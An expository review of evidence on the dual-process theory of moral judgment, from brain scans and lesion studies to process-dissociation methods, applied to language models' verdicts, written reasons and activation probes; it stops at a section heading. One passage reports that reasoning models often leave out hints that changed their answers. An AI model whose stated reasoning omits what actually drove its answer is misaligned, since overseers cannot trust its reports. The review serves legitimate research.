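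The observations in steps 1 and 3 are forward inferences, and steps 2 and 4 are reverse inferences. The last step generalises from a few unusual dilemmas to two families of moral theory, which brain scans alone could not justify.

In 2011 the philosopher Colin Klein reviewed other experiments' findings on the same cortical regions. Each region was active in a wide variety of both emotional and cognitive tasks, so none was specific to either. If a region is active about equally often in both, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Klein proposed that moral decisions draw on a network for self-projection, the ability to imagine oneself in other situations and from other points of view. People may imagine themselves more vividly in a dilemma where they shove a stranger than in one where they hit a switch. That would produce a difference in activity without a second system for moral judgment.

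In a small follow-up to the first experiment of 2001, five participants named the colours of emotional and neutral words, including some emotional words taken from the dilemmas. Compared with the neutral words, the emotional words activated many parts of the brain, but none of the regions that Greene and colleagues had labelled as emotional. The researchers reasonably concluded that the effect in the medial frontal gyrus did not come merely from reading emotional words. However, the result also means that the "emotion" regions did not respond to emotional material in the one independent check on the same people. The check was weak, because naming the colour of a word may not stir much feeling.

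Asking people to rate the dilemmas was an easier way to find out whether the personal ones were more emotional. For a later study of patients with brain damage, ten healthy people rated the actions in a similar set of dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7. The personal actions averaged 5.9 for emotional salience and the impersonal ones 3.0. These ratings support the conclusion of step 2 better than the scans do, but we can't tell from them whether the emotion produced the judgment, accompanied it or followed from it.

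### Slow answers and easy dilemmas

The response times seemed to fill that gap. If people who approved of pushing had to overcome an emotion first, the emotion was affecting their judgment. But the 2001 analysis pooled answers from different dilemmas. In 2009 McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the same data dilemma by dilemma and found that the effect depended on a few personal dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the action. The effect disappeared when they left those dilemmas out.

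An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 20 personal dilemmas. In eight of them, everybody answers "inappropriate" after three seconds. In the other twelve, people split evenly and take seven seconds whichever way they answer. The average time for "appropriate" is seven seconds, and the average for "inappropriate" is (8 × 3 + 6 × 7) / 14, or about 4.7 seconds. Approval looks more than two seconds slower, even though approving did not take longer than refusing in any of the dilemmas.

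The philosopher Selim Berker raised the same problem in 2009. He also pointed out that the easy dilemmas do not set deontology against consequentialism. One involves abandoning one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which a utilitarian also has good reason to reject. Counting these quick rejections as deontological makes deontological judgment look fast.

Greene and colleagues had noticed a related problem in 2001, which was that people might be slow to give any unpopular answer. The researchers therefore added personal dilemmas in which most people approve of the harmful act, including the crying baby. People still took longer to approve in these cases than to give the usual refusal in cases like the footbridge. This rules out unpopularity as the whole explanation, but it compares answers to different dilemmas, and the crying baby may be a harder problem.

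In a published reply, Greene accepted that McGuire and colleagues had overturned the original interpretation of the response times, but denied that the dual-process theory depended on it. In *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) calls Berker's treatment of the methods extremely misleading and in places false, and blames misunderstandings of statistics and experimental design. Berker's objection to the response times still stands because it rests on the reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues, which Greene had already accepted.

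### Unusual answers and utilitarian answers

In the footbridge case, the utilitarian answer is also the one that strikes most people as wrong. Any difference between people who approve and people who refuse might therefore come from going against intuition rather than from utilitarianism. Kahane, Wiech and colleagues set out to separate the two explanations in *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (2012).

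Kahane and colleagues needed dilemmas in which the deontological answer is counterintuitive. An example is Kant's view that one may not lie even to prevent a murder, which most people reject. They asked 18 people for their unreflective responses to a range of dilemmas and kept those on which at least 12 agreed. The deontological answer was intuitive in eight dilemmas, mostly about killing or injuring someone, and the utilitarian answer was intuitive in ten, mostly about lesser duties such as not lying. Sixteen other people then answered these dilemmas in a brain scanner.

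| | Deontological answer intuitive | Utilitarian answer intuitive |
|---|---|---|
| Typical dilemma | Killing one to save several | Lying to prevent serious harm |
| Utilitarian answer | Against intuition | With intuition |
| Deontological answer | With intuition | Against intuition |

Participants rated counterintuitive answers as more difficult than intuitive ones, but rated utilitarian and deontological answers as about equally difficult. Response times did not differ in either comparison. Counterintuitive answers were associated with more activity in several regions, including the rostral anterior cingulate, and intuitive answers with more activity in the visual and premotor cortex. When Kahane and colleagues compared the answers by moral theory, pooling both kinds of dilemma, no region was more active for utilitarian answers. The posterior cingulate and the right temporo-parietal junction,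 an area near the back of the brain often linked to thinking about other minds, were more active for deontological ones. Kahane and colleagues also examined the regions that Greene's group had linked to utilitarian judgment in 2004 and found no significant effect.

To find out what explained the differences between approval and refusal in the dilemmas about serious harm, they first compared approving of the harm with refusing to lie. Both answers are counterintuitive, but only approving of the harm is utilitarian. Of the regions that had distinguished approval from refusal, only the visual cortex also differed in this comparison. Most of the regions differed when they compared approving of the harm with approving of the lie, which is also utilitarian but more intuitive. Kahane writes in *On the Wrong Track* that pushing the man and refusing to lie were associated with strikingly similar patterns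 of activity. This similarity would be surprising if the brain had a system for utilitarian reasoning, because refusing to lie is Kant's most famous anti-utilitarian verdict.

This study is stronger evidence against the generalisation in step 5 than for a rival account. Its sample of sixteen people is small, and a region's failure to reach significance is weak evidence that it plays no part. The study also compares approval of a killing with approval of a lie. Both answers are utilitarian, but the acts differ in seriousness as well as intuitiveness. Participants took longer over the dilemmas about serious harm and found them harder, whichever answer they gave.

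Kahane and colleagues also tried to explain activity they had not expected. They suggest that the visual cortex was active because participants imagined the scene, and the premotor cortex because participants empathised with the people in it. For the anterior cingulate, they cite earlier findings that link it to weighing costs and benefits, resolving emotional conflict, judging social information, representing what others think of us, and guilt. They rightly offer these explanations only as possibilities, because a region linked to so many functions could be made to fit almost any theory of moral judgment.

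In the behavioral data alone, people who often gave utilitarian answers in one kind of dilemma were no more likely to do so in the other (the correlation was −0.14, far from significant). If people applied a moral theory, we would expect some consistency between the two. With 16 people the estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that a person's "utilitarian" answer to the footbridge case is a poor predictor of how that person judges a lie.

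### Patients with frontal damage

Studying people with damage to an emotional region of the brain can help show whether activity there causes a judgment or follows from it, which brain scans cannot show. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is important for social emotions. The patients' intelligence was generally intact, and earlier work suggested that such patients still know social and moral norms. But they had little capacity for empathy, embarrassment or guilt, and their skin did not show the normal response to disturbing pictures. The study compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

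All participants answered 50 questions adapted from Greene's dilemmas. The groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral questions or the 11 impersonal dilemmas, but the patients were more likely to approve of the harmful act on the 21 personal dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues then separated out the dilemmas that had caused problems in the response-time analysis. On eight of the personal dilemmas, all or nearly all comparison participants rejected the action, and so did all the patients. On the remaining 13, the odds that a patient approved were 4.7 times those for a healthy participant and 5.4 times those for a participant with other brain damage. If a healthy person had a 40% chance of approving, an odds ratio of 4.7 would give a patient a chance of about 76%. The difference was in the same direction on all 13 dilemmas.

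The lesion results are much stronger evidence than the scans that something in the region affects these judgments. The comparison with other kinds of brain damage makes it unlikely that any brain injury would have the same effect, and the patients' normal answers to other dilemmas make a general collapse of moral judgment unlikely. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that other groups found the same effect in patients with similar damage, and that healthy people with stronger skin responses to the dilemmas are less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. The patients do not show these skin responses before endorsing such harm.

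Koenigs and colleagues conclude that the region is critical for an intuitive, emotional system of moral judgment but not for a conscious, rational one. They suggest that without the usual reaction against harming people, the patients fall back on explicit norms, one for maximising welfare and one against harming others. Since the second norm is deontological, this explanation does not imply that the patients became consequentialists. The data show that the patients gave more of the answers a utilitarian would give, but not how they reached them.

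People can approve of pushing the man because they have calculated carefully, or because the idea of pushing him does not bother them much. The brain-imaging study *Cold or calculating?* (2013) found both possibilities in healthy people. A tendency to give counterintuitive utilitarian answers was associated with both a liking for effortful thought and psychoticism, a personality trait linked to low empathy and antisocial behaviour. During utilitarian judgments, people higher in psychoticism had less activity in the subgenual cingulate, an area linked to empathy and guilt. A liking for effortful thought had no such relationship. Lacking the aversion is enough to produce the patients' answers without extra reasoning.

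The patients do not behave like utilitarians in the Ultimatum Game either. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, which leaves both players worse off and looks more like punishing unfairness than maximising welfare. *The role of social cognition in decision making*, a 2008 review, concludes that altered emotional responsiveness is too simple an explanation to account for both these rejections and the patients' judgments in moral dilemmas. Koenigs and colleagues answer that the damage weakens social emotions such as guilt but also makes frustration harder to control, and that only the game provokes the patients personally. Their explanation is plausible, but it replaces a single emotional system with at least two emotional effects that influence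 choices in different directions.

Ventromedial damage also affects moral judgments outside dilemmas about killing. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with this damage tend to ignore the intentions behind an act and judge it mostly by its outcome. The review suggests that they have trouble considering anything they aren't currently perceiving, including other people's intentions and the future effects of their own actions. On this reading, the patients' answers look consequentialist partly because the patients leave out information that most people use, including future effects that a good consequentialist would need to consider.

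*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) reports the reverse pattern in people with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. These patients approved of utilitarian options less often than comparison participants and showed stronger emotional arousal. The arousal fits the idea that emotion leads people to reject harm. But the hippocampus is best known for memory and for imagining scenes, and it is not one of the regions from which Greene's group inferred controlled reasoning. The two kinds of damage change approval of utilitarian options in opposite directions, which could happen even if the brain has no separate system for each moral theory.

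The lesion studies therefore support one part of the dual-process theory, the claim that emotional responses help make people reject personal harm. They give much less support to the claim that people accept such harm through deliberate calculation, and none to the claim that deontological judgments in general are emotional.

### Where the dual-process theory stands

Greene's case now relies less on the original scans. In a 2008 experiment, his group gave people a second task while they considered the dilemmas. The extra load slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones, as expected if utilitarian judgment needs more mental effort. Because the experimenters manipulated the effort available, the result does not depend on inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. However, the load did not make utilitarian answers less frequent, though one might have expected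 it to if people needed to reason their way to them. Kahane and colleagues add that the study found a difference in response times between the two kinds of answer only under load.

In a later review, *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, Greene argues that the brain uses general systems for representing value, controlling thought, imagining distant events and understanding other minds to handle problems that we call moral for reasons outside neuroscience. He no longer treats moral judgment as the work of a distinct set of neural functions, which brings him closer to Klein's view. A two-process theory could still be true, because the two processes may share brain regions, but it becomes harder to identify either process from the active regions.

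The theory remains in dispute. Quinlan and Cohen titled their recent review of it *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025). Other psychologists have turned to scoring methods that try to measure concern for outcomes and aversion to harm separately, since a single answer to a dilemma mixes the two. On the evidence here, the claim that emotion makes people less willing to harm someone with their own hands is well supported for certain dilemmas. The much broader claim that deontological judgment is intuitive and consequentialist judgment is deliberate has always had less support.

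### What else differs between two sets of dilemmas

Most of the problems came from how the researchers sorted the dilemmas. The personal and impersonal sets differ in bodily violence, emotional force and probably in how vividly people imagine the scene, but they do not divide neatly by moral theory. For example, one impersonal dilemma asks whether to vote for the policy that causes more deaths, which utilitarians should judge "inappropriate". Another asks whether to keep the money from a lost wallet, which neither utilitarianism nor deontology does much to justify.

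The rule for sorting the dilemmas contains a moral principle. Greene and colleagues did not count a harm as personal if it came from deflecting an existing threat, and they note that this parallels a distinction of Thomson's. A person who applied, without emotion, a rule that forbids creating new threats but allows redirecting existing ones would also treat the two sets differently. Part of the difference in brain activity that the theory attributes to emotion could therefore come from applying that rule.

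Sorting the dilemmas better removes only some of these differences. Separating easy dilemmas from hard ones dealt with the unanimous rejections, and adding dilemmas about lying separated utilitarian answers from unusual ones, but lying is also less serious than killing. A researcher who compares a language model's activations on footbridge and switch prompts faces the same problem. A unit more active on the footbridge prompts may be responding to a duty not to kill, but it may also be responding to physical contact, a victim described as a large man, or a question that most people in the training text answered with "no".

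## Evidence from a model's answers and stated reasons

The easiest evidence to collect about a language model's moral reasoning is the verdict it gives and the explanation it writes. But Kantian and utilitarian ethics lead to the same verdict on most acts. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a Kantian and a utilitarian who both refuse to deceive a friend. The Kantian refuses because deception treats a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare. They disagree only in unusual cases, such as when a lie would save a life, so researchers rely heavily on dilemmas.

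### Turning duties into outcomes

Even a dilemma can't rule out every form of consequentialism. Consequentialising is a technique that reproduces the verdicts of a deontological theory by ranking outcomes, with the act counted as part of the outcome. In the footbridge case, one outcome is that I have killed a man and five others live, and the other is that I have killed nobody and five people die. If the second ranks higher, someone who always chooses the best outcome will refuse to push.

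A duty not to murder one person even to prevent five murders by others is harder to reproduce with a ranking of outcomes. If every murder is equally bad no matter who commits it, the outcome with one murder ranks above the outcome with five. The ranking therefore has to differ from person to person. Mine must place a world in which I commit one murder below a world in which other people commit five.

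Many philosophers think that such a ranking is not really consequentialist, since consequentialists traditionally hold that everyone should promote the same good. The philosopher Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that the technique fails for some theories for this reason and for others for different reasons. For example, some theories allow situations where every available act is wrong, but in any ranking of a few options at least one option ranks highest. Deontologists also object that the ranking gets the explanation backwards. They think pushing the man ranks low because it is wrong, and that it is wrong because it violates his rights.

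The last objection matters less when the question is how a model computes its answers, because a model could actually use such a ranking. Suppose one model adds up deaths but counts a killing it commits as 100 deaths, and another follows a rule against killing that gives way when more than 100 lives are at stake. Both refuse to push one person onto the track to save five and agree to do it to save 101, so changing the number of people on the track can't distinguish them. Refusing to push for five does rule out a model that only counts deaths, and agreeing to push for 101 rules out one with an absolute rule against killing.

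### Changing the consequences

Several researchers have looked for consequentialism by adding consequences to a dilemma and checking whether the model changes its answer. *Right vs. Right* (2024) did this for choices between two conflicting values. The larger and more advanced models changed their choices less often, which the paper interprets as an inclination towards deontology. This doesn't follow, because a model that always chose the first option listed would also ignore the consequences. To show that an answer is deontological, researchers would have to change the relevant duty and find that the answer changes with it.

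*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports nearly the opposite tendency. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harmful consequences shifted people's preferences moderately but completely reversed those of some models. The paper describes larger closed-source models as often "hyper-utilitarian". Yet adding "sleepless nights and anxiety" to the same scenario also completely reversed the preferences of models from the GPT-4 and Claude series. A utilitarian should give lost sleep some weight, but these models may be reacting to any mention of harm, whatever its size.

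### Process dissociation

Conway argues in *The Process Dissociation of Moral Judgments* that concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both contribute to every judgment, so equating a kind of judgment with a kind of process is a mistake. In *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, Conway and Gawronski (2013) adapted a method from memory research to estimate the two concerns separately.

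Process dissociation uses two versions of each moral dilemma. In the incongruent version, the harmful act has the better outcome, so concern for outcomes is a reason for it and aversion to harm is a reason against it. In the congruent version, the act does not have the better outcome, so both are reasons against it. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) describes a driver who cannot brake in time to avoid a mother and her child. In the incongruent version, the driver can swerve and hit an old lady. In the congruent version, the only place to swerve is full of children.

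The calculation assumes that concern for outcomes decides the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm decides with probability D, and when neither does, the person accepts the harm. The probability of rejecting harm is then U + (1 − U) × D in congruent dilemmas and (1 − U) × D in incongruent ones. Solving for the two unknowns gives

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

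D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U).

Suppose a model rejects harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 60% of incongruent ones. Then U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and D = 0.6 / 0.7, or about 0.86. A second model that rejects harm in 60% of both kinds would score the same on ordinary dilemmas, which are all incongruent. But its U is 0 and its D is 0.6, because its answers don't depend on whether the harm does any good.

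Conway and Gawronski found that, in people, a distracting mental task lowered U but did not change D, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised D but did not change U. This is good evidence that the scores measure at least two things, but it is less clear what D measures. Ludwig and colleagues note that D seems to reflect emotional aversion in some experiments and explicit thought about moral principles in others. *Social class and moral judgment* suggests calling the scores tendencies to maximise outcomes and to reject harm, since the answers may be consistent with a moral principle without being based on it.

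The scores also depend on the assumption that concern for outcomes takes priority. If aversion to harm takes priority instead, the first model's answers give D = 0.6 and U = (0.9 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The model then looks mainly utilitarian, whereas it looks mainly deontological under the usual assumption. Both assumptions fit the two percentages perfectly, so we can't determine from the answers which is right.

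*Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) examined the method with simulations and data from 1,010 people. Some correlations that researchers had cited in its support appeared even in random data, because they follow from the formulas. The scores were also unreliable as measures of individual people. One likely reason is that the method gives every dilemma equal weight, whether it is about the old lady in the road or killing the young Hitler to prevent a world war. Averages over many people can still be informative. A single language model is more like one person, though, and asking it the same ten questions a thousand times would not improve the questions.

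### Norms, consequences and doing nothing

Process dissociation has a particular problem with cautious models. A model that refuses to endorse any harmful act gets U = 0 and D = 1, the highest possible deontology score, and so does a model that answers "no" to everything.

The CNI model, which Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues introduced in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, deals with this by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires action, such as saving someone's life. Each dilemma has four versions:

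| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting | Consequences favour acting, norm opposes it | Both oppose acting |
| Norm requires acting | Both favour acting | Norm favours acting, consequences oppose it |

Researchers use the four rates of action to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Someone who never acts gets C = 0, N = 0 and I = 1, and no longer looks like a deontologist. As in process dissociation, the parameters apply in order. N affects the answer only when consequences have not determined it, and I only when neither consequences nor norms have.

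Critics of the CNI model point out that people often disagree with the experimenters about which norm a dilemma involves. They also object that its estimates rely on "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences. A capable language model might never give one. If such a model sides with the consequences in 90% of conflicts and with the norm in 10%, the formulas give C = 0.9 and N = 1 but cannot estimate I. A reader could mistake N = 1 for complete devotion to norms, even though the language model usually overrides them.

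Measuring the preference for inaction separately matters for language models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study comparing 285 people with four now-old models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Their answers, unlike people's, also depended on whether "yes" or "no" endorsed the act. In a standard trolley problem, either bias could be mistaken for a duty not to kill.

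Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave the CNI questionnaire to language models. They had six models rate harmful acts from 1 to 7, alone and after discussion in groups of two or three copies. In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to save five, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas. Human groups also become more utilitarian, and an earlier CNI study attributed this entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. The models instead became either less sensitive to norms or more impartial between strangers and familiar people. Keshmirian and colleagues call these differences "mechanisms", but explain in a footnote that they mean patterns in the models' outputs, not cognitive processes. The finding shows that similar verdicts can reflect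 different patterns of response, but it does not show how any of the models computes its answers.

### The reasons a model writes down

A model's written reasons might distinguish between processes that lead to the same verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) collected such reasons for 640 versions of a trolley problem in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the model must choose which of two people or groups to save. The versions varied in group size and in the people's age, gender, social status and fitness. In one condition, models wrote out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before deciding. In the other, they decided first and explained afterwards.

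Samway and colleagues read about 100 responses and identified 16 common reasons. They classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most life ahead, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone as equal, protecting the vulnerable or choosing at random. Another language model identified the reasons in each response. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the share of deontological reasons from the share of consequentialist ones.

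Roughly 53% of the reasons given before a decision were consequentialist, compared with 62% of those in explanations after it. The differences between the consequentialist and deontological shares were 0.052 and 0.230. On average, then, the chains of thought very slightly favoured consequentialist reasons, although the paper's abstract describes them as favouring deontological principles. Deontological reasons outnumbered consequentialist ones only in the dilemmas about gender and social status. The shift towards consequentialist reasons in later explanations is clearer and appeared for all four characteristics.

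The chains of thought and the explanations accompanied different decisions, so they do not establish that models decide by duty and then justify themselves by results. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Their choices were therefore more utilitarian when they reasoned first, even though they gave fewer consequentialist reasons in that condition. The prompts also differed. Models kept reasoning first whenever the prompt contained the heading "Scratchpad", so Samway and colleagues changed it to "Reasoning" in the decide-first condition.

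Some of the classifications are also doubtful. Saving the person with the greatest past contributions to society counts as consequentialist, although it rewards merit and need not improve any outcome. Choosing at random counts as deontological, but a utilitarian may also flip a coin when the options are equally good. This could help explain why all the models gave more deontological reasons when the groups were the same size. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory. They also found that models appealing more often to equality tended to save the larger group more often, presumably because they counted every life equally.

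Models trained to reason at length gave more consequentialist reasons than their closest ordinary counterparts in five of six pairs. In all six pairs, the reasoning model also chose to save the larger group more often. We would expect both changes if the reasoning guides the choice, but the training might also have changed the reasons and the choices independently.

### Whether the written reasons fixed the answer

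In one of the paper's sample responses, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people wrote that it might be slightly preferable to save the group of higher social standing, but then saved the homeless people. The classifier labelled the reasoning as an appeal to random choice and to saving the underprivileged, although the second label contradicts the model's stated preference.

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Samway and colleagues suggest that chains of thought are more faithful than later explanations, because the reasons a model gives before deciding are more strongly correlated with how often it saves the larger group. This correlation is across models, so it could hold even if each model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything, provided that models more inclined to save the larger group also mentioned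 numbers more often.

A better test introduces a cause the experimenter knows. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These were early reasoning models and the questions were not moral dilemmas, but the method would transfer easily. If swapping "yes" and "no" in a question reverses a model's verdict, and its reasoning cites human dignity both times without mentioning the wording, that reasoning has left out something that determined the verdict.

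Written reasoning can still affect the answer. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) found that six models answered 53.8% of moral questions correctly in free-form responses and 60.8% when the prompt made them reason in steps. The gain disappeared when the prompt also restricted them to a single moral theory. A chain of thought may therefore contribute to an answer without fully explaining it.

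A model's chain of thought also usually shifts between moral theories. Huang and colleagues had another language model divide 100 points among five moral theories for each of four reasoning steps. The leading theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between consecutive steps, and stayed the same throughout only 16% to 18% of responses. It often had only about 35 points, so small differences in scoring could produce some of these changes. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, where the prompt asked for "multiple perspectives". Huang and colleagues suspect that this wording encouraged the models to compare costs and benefits.

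They also report a low "faithfulness" score of about 0.19, but this score measures whether another model rates each change of theory as justified, not whether the text matches the computation. Human annotators were much more generous and endorsed 94% of the changes they checked.

### Evidence for moral competence

Most evaluations do not try to find out why a model gives its answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise them in *Beyond Verdicts* for focusing mainly on whether models match human judgments. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Julia Haas and colleagues set out what better evidence would involve. They distinguish moral performance, or producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, or producing those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026).

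Haas and colleagues ask for new questions, because a model may have seen familiar ones, and commentary on them, in training. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want evaluators to repeat each scenario with different wording and formats, since models have given opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Evaluators should also vary both details that matter morally and details that don't. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the purpose is to plan a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

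These tests would expose many of the biases described above, because a model biased towards inaction or the first option listed would ignore relevant changes or respond to irrelevant ones. The tests are less useful for telling moral theories apart, because both a Kantian and a utilitarian would treat the surprise party as relevant and the day of the week as irrelevant. In the footbridge case, the theories disagree about whether it matters in itself that the man is killed by being pushed, so an evaluator would have to take sides before marking a model's response as competent. Haas and colleagues recognise that moral standards also vary between cultures, and think that evaluations may have to vary with them.

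### Behaviour as a source of labels

Careful behavioural tests can rule out particular hypotheses, such as the idea that a model merely counts lives. They also provide the labels for studies of a model's internal activity. Researchers looking for a "consequentialist" signal first need examples of consequentialist judgment, which they usually identify from the dilemma, the verdict or the written reasons.

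Mistakes in those labels carry over into studies of internal activity that use them. When Samway and colleagues checked their classifier against human annotations, about 15% of the reasons it assigned were wrong. Suppose a study compares equal numbers of cases labelled consequentialist and not consequentialist, and 15% of the labels in each group are wrong. If a feature is active in 60% of truly consequentialist cases and 12% of others, the true likelihood ratio is 5, but the researchers would measure about 2.75.

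Systematic labeling errors can make the wrong signal look like the right one, as with task labels in brain imaging. If praise for someone's past achievements is labeled consequentialist, for example, a feature that responds to praise will appear to track the weighing of outcomes.

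## Evidence from classifiers trained on activations

Probes learn from labels of this kind. Most probes for moral theories apply logistic regression to a model's activations at one layer,

P(label = 1 | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations for one text. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best predict the labels, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. The weights define a direction in activation space and the constant sets a threshold, so a text that lies far enough along the direction gets the label 1.

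A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information the probe recovers. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, compare this to what neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A powerful classifier might work out from activity in the retina which object someone is looking at, but the retina does not recognise objects. A language model's early layers resemble the retina in this respect because they carry the words of the prompt. Ivanova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which probes recovered a property the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

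Researchers often allow only linear probes, reasoning that later layers can use whatever is easy to extract. The restriction is reasonable, but most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe may miss information that the model uses. It may also find information that the model ignores.

### The same dispute in brain imaging

Neuroscientists also use pattern classifiers, and call the method multi-voxel pattern analysis, after the small cubes, or voxels, into which a scanner divides the brain. They often conclude that the regions most useful to the classifier are the most important for the task. *A critique of multi-voxel pattern analysis* calls this a mistake. The method does not reliably show which information the brain uses or where that information is, partly because the classifier's decision rule varies from run to run. Weiskopf's button-press example illustrates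 the same problem.

Ivanova and colleagues point out that researchers can also train a model to predict activations from labels, which neuroscientists call an encoder. If a probe can recover both the number of deaths and the presence of a promise from a language model's activations on a dilemma, an encoder would show which accounts for more of the variation in those activations. That seems a better way to compare moral theories than asking which is easier to decode, though a more complicated set of labels will usually fit better simply because of its complexity.

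### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in all sentences. These labels follow no rule, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

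Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more complex probe could therefore have achieved much more of its real-task accuracy by memorising.

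The choice of measure can also change which layer looks best. Classifiers trained on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those trained on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but those trained on the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). A small difference in accuracy is therefore not enough to support a claim that a model represents a moral theory at a particular layer.

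Poldrack used "selectivity" differently, to mean how much more often a brain region is active when a process occurs than when it does not. Hewitt and Liang's measure concerns how much the probe could have learned without help from any structure in the activations. A moral probe can do well on their measure and badly on Poldrack's. If every deontology prompt with the answer "yes" contained the word "because", a probe that detected "because" would be accurate on the real labels but not on random ones. Its selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's sense would be high, even though it had detected only that word.

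*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticised Hewitt and Liang's control task for giving each word the same label everywhere. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, so the control differs in kind from the task it is meant to check. Control tasks have nevertheless remained standard, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as the baseline for probes. Researchers can also adapt them to test for a suspected shortcut. For example, the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded by recognising an activation's position in the chain of reasoning, so one of the paper's controls gives all activations from the same position the same random label. The equivalent for moral probes would be to give all activations from the same question template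 the same random label.

### Five moral categories in six models

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) carried out the most direct search for moral theories with probes, in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked whether models represent the theories separately or reduce them all to a single dimension from good to bad. They used all five categories of the ETHICS dataset and six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, two sizes of Qwen-2.5, and Llama-3.3-70B.

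Each probe learned to predict the correct answers within one category, not to distinguish deontology from utilitarianism. The deontology probe predicted whether an excuse was reasonable, and the utilitarianism probe predicted which of two scenarios was more pleasant. Each category also had its own question, such as "Is this morally acceptable?" for commonsense morality and "Is this scenario just?" for justice.

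In Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy reached about 95% for virtue ethics and 84% for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character more easily than consequences. But a probe can score well on an unbalanced set of questions by always giving the most common answer. Huang and colleagues drew 100 virtue items from the same dataset for their 2026 study of moral reasoning trajectories, and in 88.3% of them the trait did not apply. If the items in the probing study were similar, a probe that always answered "no" would score 88.3%, and a score of 95% covers only 57% of the distance from there to perfect accuracy. The utilitarianism items were balanced, so 84% covers 68% of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy.

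Xu and colleagues then tested each probe on the other categories, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model. The deontology probe was 67% accurate on virtue ethics, while the commonsense probe was only 51% accurate on justice, close to chance. Confidence usually stayed high even when a probe failed. Xu and colleagues argued that a single dimension from good to bad would have let every probe transfer about equally well, so the models must represent the theories in distinct but overlapping ways. The 67%, like the 95%, is hard to interpret because always answering "no" might have scored higher.

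DeepSeek's commonsense probe failed on all the other categories, and the paper suggests that Chinese training data may be responsible. But Qwen also comes from a Chinese company, and its probes had a different weakness. With so few models, almost any difference between them could explain why their probes performed differently.

### Conflict between probes and inconsistent answers

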